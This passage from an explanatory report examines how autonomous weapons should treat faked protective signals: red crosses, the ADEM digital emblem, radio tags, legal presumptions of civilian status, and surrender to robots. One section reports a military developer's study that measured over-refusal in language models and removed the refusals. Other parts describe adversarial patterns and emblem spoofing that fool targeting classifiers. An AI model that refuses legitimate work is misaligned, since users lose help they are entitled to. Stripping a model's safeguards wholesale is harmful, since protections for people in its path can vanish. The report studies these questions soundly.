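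They expected critics to object that enemies would simply paint red crosses on things. Their first answer was that a fake could help the attacker, whose staff could check marked sites with the Red Cross. A cross that the organisation didn't know about would stand out. Wide-area surveillance might also detect new crosses, because the symbol is conspicuous. As a further safeguard, the weapon would respond only to unexpected protected objects. If planners already knew about a cross on a building and had concluded that it was false, the weapon would not override their judgement. It would also log the event for later review.

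Limiting the refusal to unexpected objects does the most to stop the enemy from triggering it at will. The limit works against a fake that stays in one place long enough for planners to investigate. It would do little against the convoy, which appeared at dusk and attacked within minutes. The convoy's entries in the protected registry would also have passed the kind of check that Galliott and Scholz recommend. The limit also moves the dangerous judgment from the weapon to the planners. If they wrongly decide that a real clinic is a known fake, its cross is no longer unexpected, and the refusal, which is the last safeguard, does not operate.

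Galliott and Scholz also considered patterns designed to fool image recognition. One team had altered stop signs so that a classifier labelled every one as a speed limit sign. Another team ran the same signs through a detector, which first has to find the sign in a scene, and it identified them correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz concluded that it is hard to conceive of a trick that works from every angle and distance and in all light, though they wanted more research. This is reassuring about altered stop signs, but it doesn't apply to an enemy who paints an ordinary red cross on an ammunition truck, because software that detects a red cross there is correct.

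*AI in Weapons*, the conference version of Scholz and Galliott's proposal, states that designers should study countermeasures to harden the system. Scholz and Galliott want open access to the code and to a library of red cross images, so that people everywhere can test the system under realistic conditions, poorer states can afford it and arms companies come under pressure to adopt it. Openness would also spare an enemy the need to probe the system. The proposal assumes that many testers will find and repair weaknesses faster than enemies can exploit them. That may be true of flaws in recognising a cross, which better training can fix, but it is less true of the rule that a cross stops an attack, because anyone who reads the published rule will know to paint a cross.

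They conclude that countermeasures do not weaken the moral case for such weapons. This is easier to accept when the weapons are compared with existing munitions, since a missile that cannot refuse will hit a hospital if it is given the hospital's coordinates by mistake. Adding a refusal saves some hospitals, though the attacker will lose the chance to strike some lawful targets when enemies abuse it. The argument is weaker for a defensive system such as the one facing the convoy, because a false refusal can lead to the deaths of the people the system is meant to defend.

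### Refusals that developers removed

Research on language models provides evidence on whether armies and their suppliers tolerate inconvenient refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops models for military use. The researchers asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, to write questions that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. They put the resulting 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. Software then separated outright refusals from evasive answers and from cases where the model lacked the information.

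The highest refusal rate of any model was 98.2%. Among the general-purpose models, the highest answer rate was 66.7%. The company's own military model, built on a public one, answered only 3.0% of the questions. After the researchers removed refusals from it, the model answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tests fell by an average of 2%. A version with more refusals removed answered about 93% of the questions but scored about 14% lower on the other military tests and 5% to 6% lower on general ones. The researchers regard such losses as unacceptable and want future military models to refuse no legitimate questions.

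The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the refusal rates do not describe everyday use. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly. Most importantly, the study measured refusals to answer questions, not responses to faked protection. No enemy triggered these refusals, and no model refused because it had classified a target as a clinic.

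The study does support the claim that at least one military developer treats refusals as defects once they get in users' way. If a developer will remove a model's reluctance to discuss explosives, it would surely face more pressure to remove a refusal that let a fake ambulance reach a checkpoint. But a model that refuses nearly every question in such a set is of little use to a soldier, whereas a drone that spares ambulances and is occasionally deceived still does most of its job, so people may tolerate a refusal that is usually right.

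FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only the safety behaviours that prevent soldiers from conducting a mission. It is unclear how that test applies to a planning model's refusal to help attack a suspected clinic. A staff officer under pressure could easily say that the refusal is blocking his mission, while his legal adviser could reply that sparing clinics is part of the mission. A developer who removes refusals in bulk might never notice the question.

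### What the forecast can justify

If the sceptics are right that armies will abandon a refusal that enemies keep exploiting, whether stricter criteria save more medics depends on how soon the army would give up. In an invented example, 100 real ambulances a month pass under an army's drones for a year. The drones spare 95 of them a month with a trusting setting and 80 with a strict one. If the army removes the refusal altogether, other checks still spare 40. Over the year, the strict setting spares 960 ambulances. If the army abandons the trusting setting after three months, the total is 645. But if it keeps that setting for nine months, the total is 975, and the strict setting would have led to more deaths. Real figures would be hard to obtain, but anyone who defends stricter criteria on these grounds is relying on some estimate of them.

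The calculation also treats the army's future conduct as something the army can't control. But the commander who raises the threshold today may be the person who would otherwise remove the refusal tomorrow. If he makes this argument, he is saying that he will believe fewer real medics now because he expects to believe none later, and he could decide otherwise. The decision doesn't belong to an outside engineer or a legal adviser, so she may honestly predict that the army will abandon a trusting system and try to save what protection she can.

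The law does not help the commander here, because his duties do not depend on the enemy's conduct. Kwik notes that one of these duties is to make AI systems resilient against deception. Resilience can include scepticism about sensor data, but an army does not become more resilient in any useful sense if it catches false ambulances merely by accepting more attacks on real ones.

The compliance paradox shows that protective signals need defending, but not how to defend them. An army could improve its sensors, investigate why a fake worked, or press for the punishment of commanders who order fakes. Each of these measures makes faking less rewarding, and none requires a machine to reject more genuine signals. White, Kwik and Velenczei themselves conclude that designers should make systems harder to exploit without abandoning the protections the law requires.

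Sceptics can fairly answer that sensors take months to improve and prosecutions take years, while the next fake convoy may come tonight. In the meantime the army could stop vehicles further from its positions, put a person back in charge of the decision, or take the automated system off that road. Each option has drawbacks for the army. Kwik notes that an enemy may deceive an AI system to make its owner lose faith in it and withdraw it, so withdrawal would be a small victory for the enemy. Raising the threshold for refusing to fire would keep the system on the road but shift some of the risk to the crews of real ambulances.

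## The case for proof instead of suspicion

The ambulance crews would not have to face that risk if they could show a drone something the enemy cannot copy. Supporters of this approach, called authentication, agree that fakes are a serious problem, but they want to make the signal harder to fake rather than have drones discount everyone's signals. Web browsers already use authentication. A thief can copy a bank's website exactly, but without the bank's secret key he cannot prove to a browser that his copy belongs at the bank's address.

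The Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, is the most developed scheme for letting attackers, some of which will be machines, check protection by technical means. It marks computer systems, such as a hospital's servers, as off limits to cyberattack, and was not built to protect ambulances from drones. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the ICRC chose ADEM after nearly four years of consultations with states, Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations and experts. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* (2025), ICRC technical adviser Mauro Vignati said that developers must program attack software that runs without human intervention to look for the emblem.

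### How ADEM works

ADEM relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key signs a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) sets out who signs what.

A hospital that wants to mark its patient-records server issues the emblem itself, as a short signed statement that lists the server's internet address and the dates the emblem is valid. This proves little on its own, since anyone can create a key and sign a similar statement. So an authority, such as a state or a non-governmental organisation, signs an endorsement confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark. The hospital also has to link its main key to its own web domain through a certificate in public logs,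 which prevents it from later denying that it used the key.

An attacker who has found the server looks for an emblem before going further. His software verifies the signatures, checks that the endorsements form an unbroken chain and have not expired, and confirms that the emblem stays within the limits they set. It then checks the hospital's domain and any endorsements from outside authorities, and assigns a grade. The highest grade means that an authority whose key the attacker already trusts has vouched for the hospital. Linker suggests that a military unit might trust the keys of its own state and its allies.

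In war, though, the hospital and the authority that endorsed it will often both be on the enemy's side. The attacker can confirm that the enemy's health ministry vouched for the server, but not that the ministry was honest. D'Cunha and Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, want each party to authorise its own users, as it does for the painted cross, with no central body in control. A government willing to hide ammunition under a red cross could therefore certify a military server as a hospital's.

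Authentication works much better against deceivers whom no authority will endorse, such as a software agent that has learned to pose as the ICRC, than against a dishonest state. When a state lies, the main benefit of authentication is evidence, because the state has signed the false claim. A hospital could also collect endorsements from organisations that both sides trust and that are willing to vouch for it.

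A party can misuse a valid emblem without a false endorsement. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) describes a party that copies an emblem file onto unauthorised devices, or routes the traffic of its own unprotected machines through a protected one. An ADEM emblem names the address it covers, so a copy on a server elsewhere should fail the check. Military traffic relayed through a protected hospital server is harder to catch, since it appears to come from an address the emblem covers. The paper proposes replacing the fixed emblem with a proof that the device generates afresh.

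ADEM limits abuse after the fact mainly through expiry and revocation. Every emblem and endorsement has an end date, and an authority can cap the lifetime of the emblems it endorses. Linker's sample emblem lasts about 31 days. If a thief steals a hospital's key, the provider of the certificate linking that key to the hospital's domain can revoke the certificate, and a full check of the hospital's identity will then fail. Linker recommends that attackers' software consult revocation lists offline, as some web browsers do. Shorter lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen key, but they also require a hospital under bombardment to renew its emblems and endorsements more often.

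### Checking without raising an alarm

An attacker will not check an emblem if doing so warns the target. If each query left a trace on the server, anyone displaying a digital emblem would learn that somebody was interested in them. A military headquarters could then publish an emblem purely as an alarm, even if it expected no attacker to believe it. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) warn of this misuse in *Digital Emblems* and require that attackers be able to find and verify wartime emblems undetected. D'Cunha and Vignati note that the painted cross already has this property, because looking at it does not alert the people underneath. A digital check could work similarly if the attacker's query were hidden among many identical queries from other people.

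Secrecy makes it harder to hold attackers to account. Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, argues in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the emblem will stop attackers from claiming they did not know. But if a hospital cannot detect an attacker checking its emblem, it cannot prove afterwards that he did. Fainchtein and colleagues separate proof that an emblem was available at the time of an attack from proof that the attacker retrieved and verified it. The hospital could have proof of availability without endangering secrecy, but only the attacker can document that he verified the emblem.

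Stoll's argument still has some force because Fainchtein and colleagues hold that armed forces must check whether the systems they act against bear an emblem. An attacker who never checked therefore has a poor excuse. An army could log every check its AI system makes and open the log to investigators after a strike, but this relies on the army to preserve evidence against itself.

### From prototype to standard

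The ICRC presented a prototype digital emblem, developed with ETH Zurich, at CERN in Geneva on 9 July 2026, launching what ICRC (2026) calls Phase II of the project. Its partners at the launch included the Swiss and Saudi governments, the International Telecommunication Union and Microsoft, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). Several national Red Cross societies have tried the prototype, and Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing and refining it will take several more years. Nobody yet knows what it will cost to use. States would also have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or, more slowly, by negotiating a new protocol.

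ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that the organisers of an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, honoured the project as an outstanding case on 2 November 2026. The honour is a sign of diplomatic interest rather than technical progress.

The technical standard is at an early stage. Fainchtein and colleagues wrote their draft, dated 6 July 2026, for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The draft lists requirements but does not define a protocol. The charter in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* requires the group to complete the requirements first, then an architecture and only then a protocol. The group had scheduled the last call for comments on the requirements for November 2025. Linker's specification is a separate proposal, and its January 2026 version was due to lapse on 19 July.

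The current charter also ties each emblem to a fully qualified domain name, which is the full internet name of a particular server. It leaves out QR codes, Bluetooth and the short-range chips used in contactless cards. This suits a hospital's website, but a drone's camera image of a van contains no domain name to look up, so for now the standard under development would not let a drone check an ambulance. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that wartime emblems would benefit from other methods because some assets have no domain name, and they mention possible extensions, such as a chip that marks whatever it is attached to.

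### An emblem for missiles and drones

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues address that gap with a cross-frequency emblem in *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), a paper funded by the German defence ministry. A painted cross is visible only in ordinary light, while many weapons also search with radar or thermal cameras, often far from any human observer. They illustrate the problem with two near-identical British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics, with only small crosses to tell them apart.

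In the check for a fixed site such as a hospital, the site constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a secure code. An approaching missile receives the signal, works out its own position by satellite navigation and checks a database to see whether a protected site is registered at that location and whether the code is authentic. If both are confirmed, the missile sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. Once the tag replies, the missile must abandon the attack and steer out of the protected zone.

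Each stage blocks a different kind of fake. A copied radar code fails if the database lists no hospital at that position, and a false signal sent from far away fails if no tag responds at the site. None of the stages would detect ammunition stored in the hospital's basement.

A missile would have little time to check a tag. Hinck and colleagues estimate that long-range signals could give up to 30 seconds' warning before a missile arrives, but the tags have a range of several kilometres at best. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers three kilometres in 12 seconds, and in that time it has to send its query, receive the reply and turn away. The simplest tags also hold only about one kilobyte of data, while a standard digital certificate takes up one or two, so engineers would have to compress the certificate.

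Hinck and colleagues count the warning as an advantage because staff might evacuate the building. But it conflicts with the secrecy that ADEM's designers consider essential. A missile that sends a radio query reveals its approach, so an enemy who installed the same equipment at a command post would be warned of the attack even if the fake failed every other part of the check.

They say openly that faking this emblem could be more tempting than faking a painted cross, because a painted cross works only if a person believes it, while this emblem could stop an attack automatically, perhaps without any human involvement. The deception would also be harder to expose. People can photograph a painted truck, but they cannot see a radio signal, and the operators of a drone with poor communications may never learn that it spared a target.

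Adding a human operator does not remove the advantage the enemy gains by faking protection. Even if the operator correctly rejects a fake, the enemy can use the wait to defend himself or shoot down the drone. Hinck and colleagues accept this risk because they still want a person to handle unclear cases, such as when the weapon cannot reach the database.

Jamming creates the opposite danger, because anyone who blocks the hospital's radar signal can make the site unrecognisable to a weapon that depends on that signal. An army's ordinary jamming of enemy drones might accidentally do the same to its own hospitals.

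Hinck and colleagues also disagree with the ICRC about who should be in charge. They prefer a central neutral authority, probably the ICRC itself, that could revoke misused emblems, or even every emblem held by an offending faction. Revoking all of a faction's emblems would strongly deter fraud, but missiles could then no longer verify that honest hospitals on that side are protected, even though their patients would have the same legal protection as before.

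### An ambulance with a broken transmitter

Suppose ambulances have working tags too, and one ambulance's tag fails on the way to the front. The ambulance still has its painted cross and its patients, and it is still legally protected because, as D'Cunha and Vignati stress, digital emblems leave the underlying rules unchanged. But the drone now has less evidence of that protection.

As more real ambulances carry working authentication tags, the lack of one can become stronger evidence of fraud. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 real ambulances and 10 trucks painted to look like them use a road, and none has a tag. A vehicle with a red cross is then real in 100 cases out of 110, or 91%. The medical service then fits every ambulance with a tag, and 95 of the tags work. Of the 15 vehicles that now show a cross without a working tag, only five are real, or 33%. The crew of an ambulance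 with a broken tag has done nothing differently, but a well-calibrated classifier would now rate their vehicle as probably fake. If only half the ambulances had working tags, a vehicle without one would still be real in 50 cases out of 60, or 83%.

Tags are also most likely to fail where the power is out, where one side is jamming or where an ambulance has already been hit, and these are places with many wounded people. Similarly, a hospital using ADEM could lose its connection and be unable to renew an endorsement before it expires. The verification procedure would then grade its emblem as invalid, although the hospital is still treating patients.

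Many genuine medical workers may never display an emblem. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most international medical charities use their own logos, even when they could get permission to use the red cross or red crescent. A system that learned to expect a certified emblem would misjudge them.

An army could adopt a rule that proof counts only in favour of protection. If a vehicle shows valid proof, the drone holds fire. If it shows none, the drone applies the same refusal criteria it used before the army introduced authentication, and it draws no inference from the missing signal even if a classifier could. The crew with the broken tag would then be no worse off. Ambulances whose crosses are covered in mud would be safer, because the tag would identify them when the camera could not.

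But the 10 painted trucks would also get through as often as before, and any stricter rule that stopped them would bring the crew with the broken tag back under suspicion. Proof can therefore replace suspicion only if nearly everyone entitled to protection can supply it when a machine checks for it. As a compromise, a missing signal could be a reason to look longer or call an operator, but never a reason to fire. This would catch some of the trucks, but it would also cause the delays that help a faker.

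How an army should resolve the remaining doubt is both a legal and a technical question. Engineers can at least record "no valid emblem" separately from a finding that the vehicle was a fake, so that no one later mistakes the first for the second.

### People who cannot carry proof

An authority can certify a lasting fact, such as that a building is a hospital, but it cannot certify a surrender in advance. If every soldier carried a "surrender" tag to switch on when needed, the tag would prove only that someone had issued it, and a soldier planning an ambush could switch his on too. A tag issued before a battle also cannot show that its owner has since been wounded, and an unconscious soldier may be unable to switch one on.

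To protect civilians, a state could in principle issue every resident with a digital credential, but it would have to reach people who had fled, lost their belongings or never trusted the government, and take the credential back from anyone who joined the fighting. Hinck and colleagues warn that their own proposal has huge potential for constant surveillance of civilians and soldiers. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that digital emblems could one day mark schools, care homes and water supplies. Marking fixed sites like these is more practical, but it would not help a family on the road.

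Medics on the move are an intermediate case. They cannot carry a radar transmitter, and a moving vehicle has no fixed position to enter in a database. A powerful beacon would also reveal their location, and that of nearby troops, from a long distance. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend short-range tags or visible emblems for mobile units.

For everyone else, Hinck and colleagues consider reversing the system. Manufacturers would build a radio tag into every handheld weapon, armies would add tags to the weapons they already own, and autonomous systems would treat people without a tag as protected. Civilians would then have nothing to prove. But a fighter could gain protection by removing the tag from his rifle, which is far easier than forging a certificate, and the scheme would need the cooperation of every state and arms manufacturer. It would also have to recognise a wounded soldier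 whose tagged rifle lay beside him. For this, Hinck and colleagues turn to software that judges posture, movement and body heat, though they acknowledge that fighters could work out which postures the software treats as protected and rehearse them.

If authentication makes false medical emblems useless, the enemy may switch to wearing civilian clothes or faking surrender. Medics with working tags would then be safer, but civilians and people surrendering would face more suspicion.

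### Whether attackers spare what they know is protected

Even perfect proof helps only if the attacker acts on it. On 3 October 2015, US airstrikes destroyed a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Hinck and colleagues cite this attack and one on the Al-Atareb hospital in Syria as evidence that forces have struck medical sites even after receiving their coordinates.

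Kunduz is strong evidence that telling an army where a hospital is does not guarantee its safety. It is weaker evidence about what attackers do when they know a building is a hospital, because shared coordinates do not establish that the people who fired knew. Coordinates sent to a headquarters still have to reach the planners and the aircraft, where someone has to match them to the building in the gunsight, and any of these steps can fail.

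A signal from the building itself would bypass much of that chain, which is the best argument for an emblem that weapons can read directly. If a weapon received the signal and had to abort, the hospital's protection would no longer depend on offices passing a message correctly. But a commander who believed the signal was false, or did not care whether it was true, could order an override. Hinck and colleagues admit that developers could build in an override or leave out the code that responds to the emblem.

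The ICRC is betting that most attackers will not use emblems to find targets. Laurent Gisel, who heads its unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people might have feared in 1864 that the new red cross would draw fire on ambulances, and that "the opposite proved true". He offered no figures, and attackers of that era could usually see what they were shooting at. Fainchtein and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that displaying an emblem may sometimes make an attack more likely, and they require that a hospital be able to remove its emblem without leaving any sign that it was there. To a machine, a hospital that has done this looks like a building that never had an emblem. A system that treats missing proof as suspicious would therefore put the hospital at risk for hiding from attackers who target hospitals.

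## What the law requires when a protective signal is doubtful

An attacker who finds a building without an emblem, or an ambulance whose tag does not respond, may not know whether the law lets him fire. If he holds fire, his own side bears the risk that he is wrong, and if he fires, the people he fires on bear it. Supporters and critics of hardening disagree first about how to divide this risk. Additional Protocol I divides it through several rules, which do not treat all doubtful signals the same way.

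### The rules on doubt

Article 48, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies to autonomous weapons, requires armies to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50(1), anyone whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Soldiers should therefore not attack such a person until they have further information, according to the ICRC's commentary, which the law professor Arthur van Coller cites in *Redefining Doubt*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using one for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

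Many vehicles fall outside Article 52(3). Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023) that it excludes objects not used solely for civilian purposes, including means of transport. A farm pickup carrying wounded neighbours may therefore get no benefit of the doubt, although the people inside do. A combat AI that classified only the vehicle would miss the rule that helps the pickup, because that rule depends on who is inside.

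The law gives soldiers and their medics less protection when a signal is doubtful. A uniformed soldier with his hands half raised is plainly not a civilian, so Article 50(1) does not apply to him. Under Article 41, the rule on surrender, the soldier must make his intention clear and the attacker must recognise it when he should, but the article sets no default for a gesture that remains ambiguous.

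The law also doesn't presume that an army medic is protected when a camera cannot read his armband. He has to rely on Article 57(2), quoted by Kobi Leins and Helen Durham in Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, which obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and not under special protection. The article does not settle what an attacker should conclude if he still can't tell after checking.

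The treaties governing civil wars contain no presumption of civilian status. Nasu and Watts think it is unsettled whether customary law contains one. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, says he believes it does and cites a 2004 appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal.

These duties still apply when the enemy fakes protected status. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians, which expressly include the duty to take precautions. Article 20 forbids reprisals against the wounded, medical staff and medical units.

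But Article 51(8) allows an army to take past fraud into account. If enemy fighters have been using vehicles painted as ambulances on a road all week, a commander may consider that when he judges the next ambulance. He may not use it as a reason to check less carefully. The distinction is subtle, because even a commander who checks just as carefully will now believe fewer of the real crews.

The law limits how far he can rely on such information. Until 2023 the US Law of War Manual rejected any presumption of civilian status, yet it still forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". If nothing about this particular ambulance is suspicious, other people's fraud on the same road is close to a merely speculative reason for attacking it.

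### The warning rule for medical units

The law already provides a procedure for an attacker who suspects that the enemy is misusing a hospital. The hospital keeps its protection by default. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit loses protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit whenever appropriate, and protection ends only if the unit ignores it. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 has a similar rule for army medical units.

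Article 13 also lists things that do not count as harmful acts, including the staff's light weapons, armed guards, soldiers who are there for medical reasons, and small arms that staff have taken from patients and not yet handed in. A classifier could easily treat all of these as signs of military use. On video, a hospital near the front would often look like a barracks, because both may have uniformed men at the door and rifles piled in the corridor.

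An attacker who follows this procedure does not lower anyone's protection by being suspicious. Suspicion gives him reason to investigate further, and if he finds evidence of a harmful act, he has reason to give a warning. The hospital never has to prove its honesty. A missing digital tag is not a harmful act, so under Article 13 it could never end a medical unit's protection, however rare broken tags became.

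A drone could follow these steps in the same order. If the signal were doubtful, the drone would warn the vehicle by loudspeaker or radio, and it would need evidence of what the people inside were doing before it could go further.

The warning procedure covers real medical units that someone misuses, but not fake ones. An ammunition truck with a painted cross was never a medical unit, so its driver has no right to a warning. From the air, the attacker often can't tell the two apart. A warning is then useful as a test, because a real crew can stop and open the doors, while a driver carrying shells has reason not to. But it is a poor test of a crew that can't hear it, and it is unfair to a hospital whose patients are too ill to move before the deadline.

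A warning also takes time, and the convoy in the Lieber Institute scenario needed only minutes. The words "whenever appropriate" allow a very short deadline, or none, when soldiers are already under fire from the building. An army could interpret them to cover most cases in which it felt threatened. The ICRC sees this happening across the law of war, with narrow exceptions for military necessity widening until they displace the rules.

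### How much doubt is too much

Few lawyers read Article 50(1) as forbidding an attack whenever there is any doubt. Soldiers are rarely certain in combat, so such a rule would forbid most attacks. Schmitt calls that reading unrealistic and contrary to the drafting history. He relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 Galić judgment, under which nobody may attack a person if it is unreasonable, given the circumstances and the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. The United Kingdom applies the article's rule on doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". Even the ICRC's guidance on civilians who take part in fighting lets an attacker consider how urgent the decision is and how much harm a mistake could do to his own forces.

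The United States never ratified the Protocol, and for years it rejected the presumption outright. Its 2015 manual said that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows. It also predicted that fighters would exploit the presumption by hiding among civilians, putting those civilians in greater danger. Nasu and Watts trace this view to W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and military lawyer who complained that the presumption placed the whole burden on the attacking force. Parks's worry about human soldiers is close to the compliance paradox that White, Kwik and Velenczei describe for machines.

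In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Members of Congress had demanded a clear statement of this presumption months earlier. Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's general counsel, announced the change in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The Department of Defense added that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" if they judge the available information in good faith. The manual lists several circumstances that affect whether a judgment is reasonable, including the time available, the danger to civilians from a mistake, the military advantage and "risks to friendly forces".

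Critics objected to the new wording for different reasons. Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warned that it could endanger both civilians and warfighters. Nasu and Watts recall that the Protocol's negotiators deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the rule on persons, partly so that soldiers would understand it. They object that the American presumption goes further than the treaty because it applies even when nobody has any doubt. Van Coller would drop both verbs and tell soldiers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, since that instruction describes how to behave and requires no theory of evidence.

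Brian Cox, who used to advise commanders, raises the most troublesome objection for machines. In Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, he writes that doubt "almost always exists", so a lawyer would have to tell a commander to presume civilian status without saying how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise found that the manual's update left people confused about how to implement it. A soldier can at least work with the word "reasonable", but an engineer has to turn it into something a program can calculate.

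Schmitt thinks no single threshold would be right, because the more valuable a suspected military target would be if it were real, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. He also thinks experienced officers weigh this intuitively. If he is right, engineers would have to write down in advance how many mistaken deaths each kind of target was worth risking. An enemy has most reason to fake protection for his most valuable cargo, so the system would allow the most error wherever an ambulance might be hiding something important. A real ambulance that happened to drive past a command post would therefore be at greater risk of attack.

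A force can often check a doubtful object's status instead of guessing. Van Coller reports that Nigeria does this by stopping and searching the object. This requires somebody on the ground, which a force that relies on drones may not have.

The American test depends entirely on the information available. Leins and Durham ask who is responsible when that information comes from a commercial satellite or a software company and somebody has tampered with it. An enemy could use tampered data to disguise its own trucks. It could also make a real ambulance look like a weapons truck, then publicise the attack on it.

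Information also depends on the people who collect it. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled the top US commanders in early 2025 about cutting the programme that helped them avoid harming civilians, and none supported eliminating it. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". Hegseth gutted the programme anyway, though the Pentagon may now revive part of it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that he also replaced the senior lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Central Command's warning was a prediction, not a count of mistakes, but it came from officers who had used the programme. It did not concern the wording of the manual.

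In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always remains in the loop for critical decisions.

### A robot with no life to lose

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist behind the "ethical governor", has long argued that robots can be more patient than soldiers. A soldier who waits to find out whether a stranger is armed may be killed, but if a robot waits and guesses wrong, only a machine is lost. A robot therefore need not shoot first, and its designers can let it take risks they would not ask a person to take.

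During the negotiations, the American delegation raised one of the main objections to the doubt rules, arguing that nobody could expect a soldier risking his life on the battlefield to give doubtful objects the benefit of a presumption. That was a fair point about soldiers, but it does not apply to a machine operating alone, because no soldier's life is at risk.

Arkin's argument is moral, but the American manual also gives it legal force. If risks to friendly forces help determine what is reasonable, removing those risks should raise the standard an attacker has to meet. An army that copied its soldiers' rules of engagement into a robot would give the robot an allowance for danger it does not face.

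The obvious objection to waiting is that armies usually post sentry robots to protect something, and if a robot waits too long, the soldiers behind it will die. Waiting also helps only if it gives time for something useful, usually for a person to check the image. Communications may fail, or the attack may be over before anyone answers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), adds that the ability to fight without a communications link is perhaps the main advantage of autonomous weapons, so an army that required human permission for every shot would give up much of the reason for buying them.

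That last point concerns military value, and losing an advantage does not necessarily give an army legal grounds for complaint. The serious part of the reply is the danger to soldiers, which limits Arkin's argument to cases where only the robot is at risk, rather than refuting it.

Henderson and colleagues suggested in 2015 that unmanned vehicles might require lawyers to reconsider "where the risk should lie between adversaries". They were discussing an underwater drone that looks like a fish, and they excluded cases involving specially protected emblems or the distinction between fighters and civilians. Their suggestion therefore does not support moving the risk of fakes onto ambulance crews.

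### Surrendering to a machine

Even a robot that can wait before firing would need to understand a great deal to recognise surrender. Sparrow first argues that perceiving it is difficult, because recognising that a soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands is harder than recognising a soldier. This part of his argument is weaker now because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2015.

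His argument about intention has held up better. The signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit. A tank crew may turn the turret backwards and climb out, while a submarine may surface with a white flag. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to make this so plain to the enemy that failing to notice would be negligent. People have a lot of practice in reading each other's intentions, and a machine does not gain that practice by having a sharper camera.

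Feigned surrender adds to the difficulty. Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who appear to be surrendering if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. A robot that could never conclude this would be easy to trick, because a unit could raise its hands whenever the robot came near and resume fighting when it left. If the unit opened fire as soon as the robot aborted its attack, the robot might well recognise the trick.

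A second surrender by the same unit is harder to judge. Before firing, the robot would have to establish with extremely high confidence that both the earlier surrender and this one were fake. Soldiers who faked a surrender in the morning may surrender sincerely that afternoon, after half their unit has been killed.

Robots also cannot take prisoners. Soldiers might surrender to one knowing that it will spare them and that nobody is coming to collect them, and Sparrow thinks they could rightly rejoin the war after a reasonable time. They need not have deceived anyone. But an army that kept meeting the same soldiers might start to regard every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he says would be "disastrous". This possibility is a concern for hardening because the apparent evidence of fake surrenders would result from the robots' inability to take prisoners.

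The ethicist Stephen Coleman holds that nobody can surrender unless a unit that can accept the surrender is present. On this view, a robot would not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow replies that letting such a robot roam for long periods would be wrong, because the enemy would have no way to give up, and the law forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors.

He also considers giving troops electronic surrender beacons. These would remove the recognition problem only if armies accepted no other form of surrender, because otherwise the robot would still have to understand raised hands. Under that rule, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to a robot at all. He would be in the same position as the ambulance with the broken tag, except that the rule would explicitly allow the robot to fire because the signal was missing.

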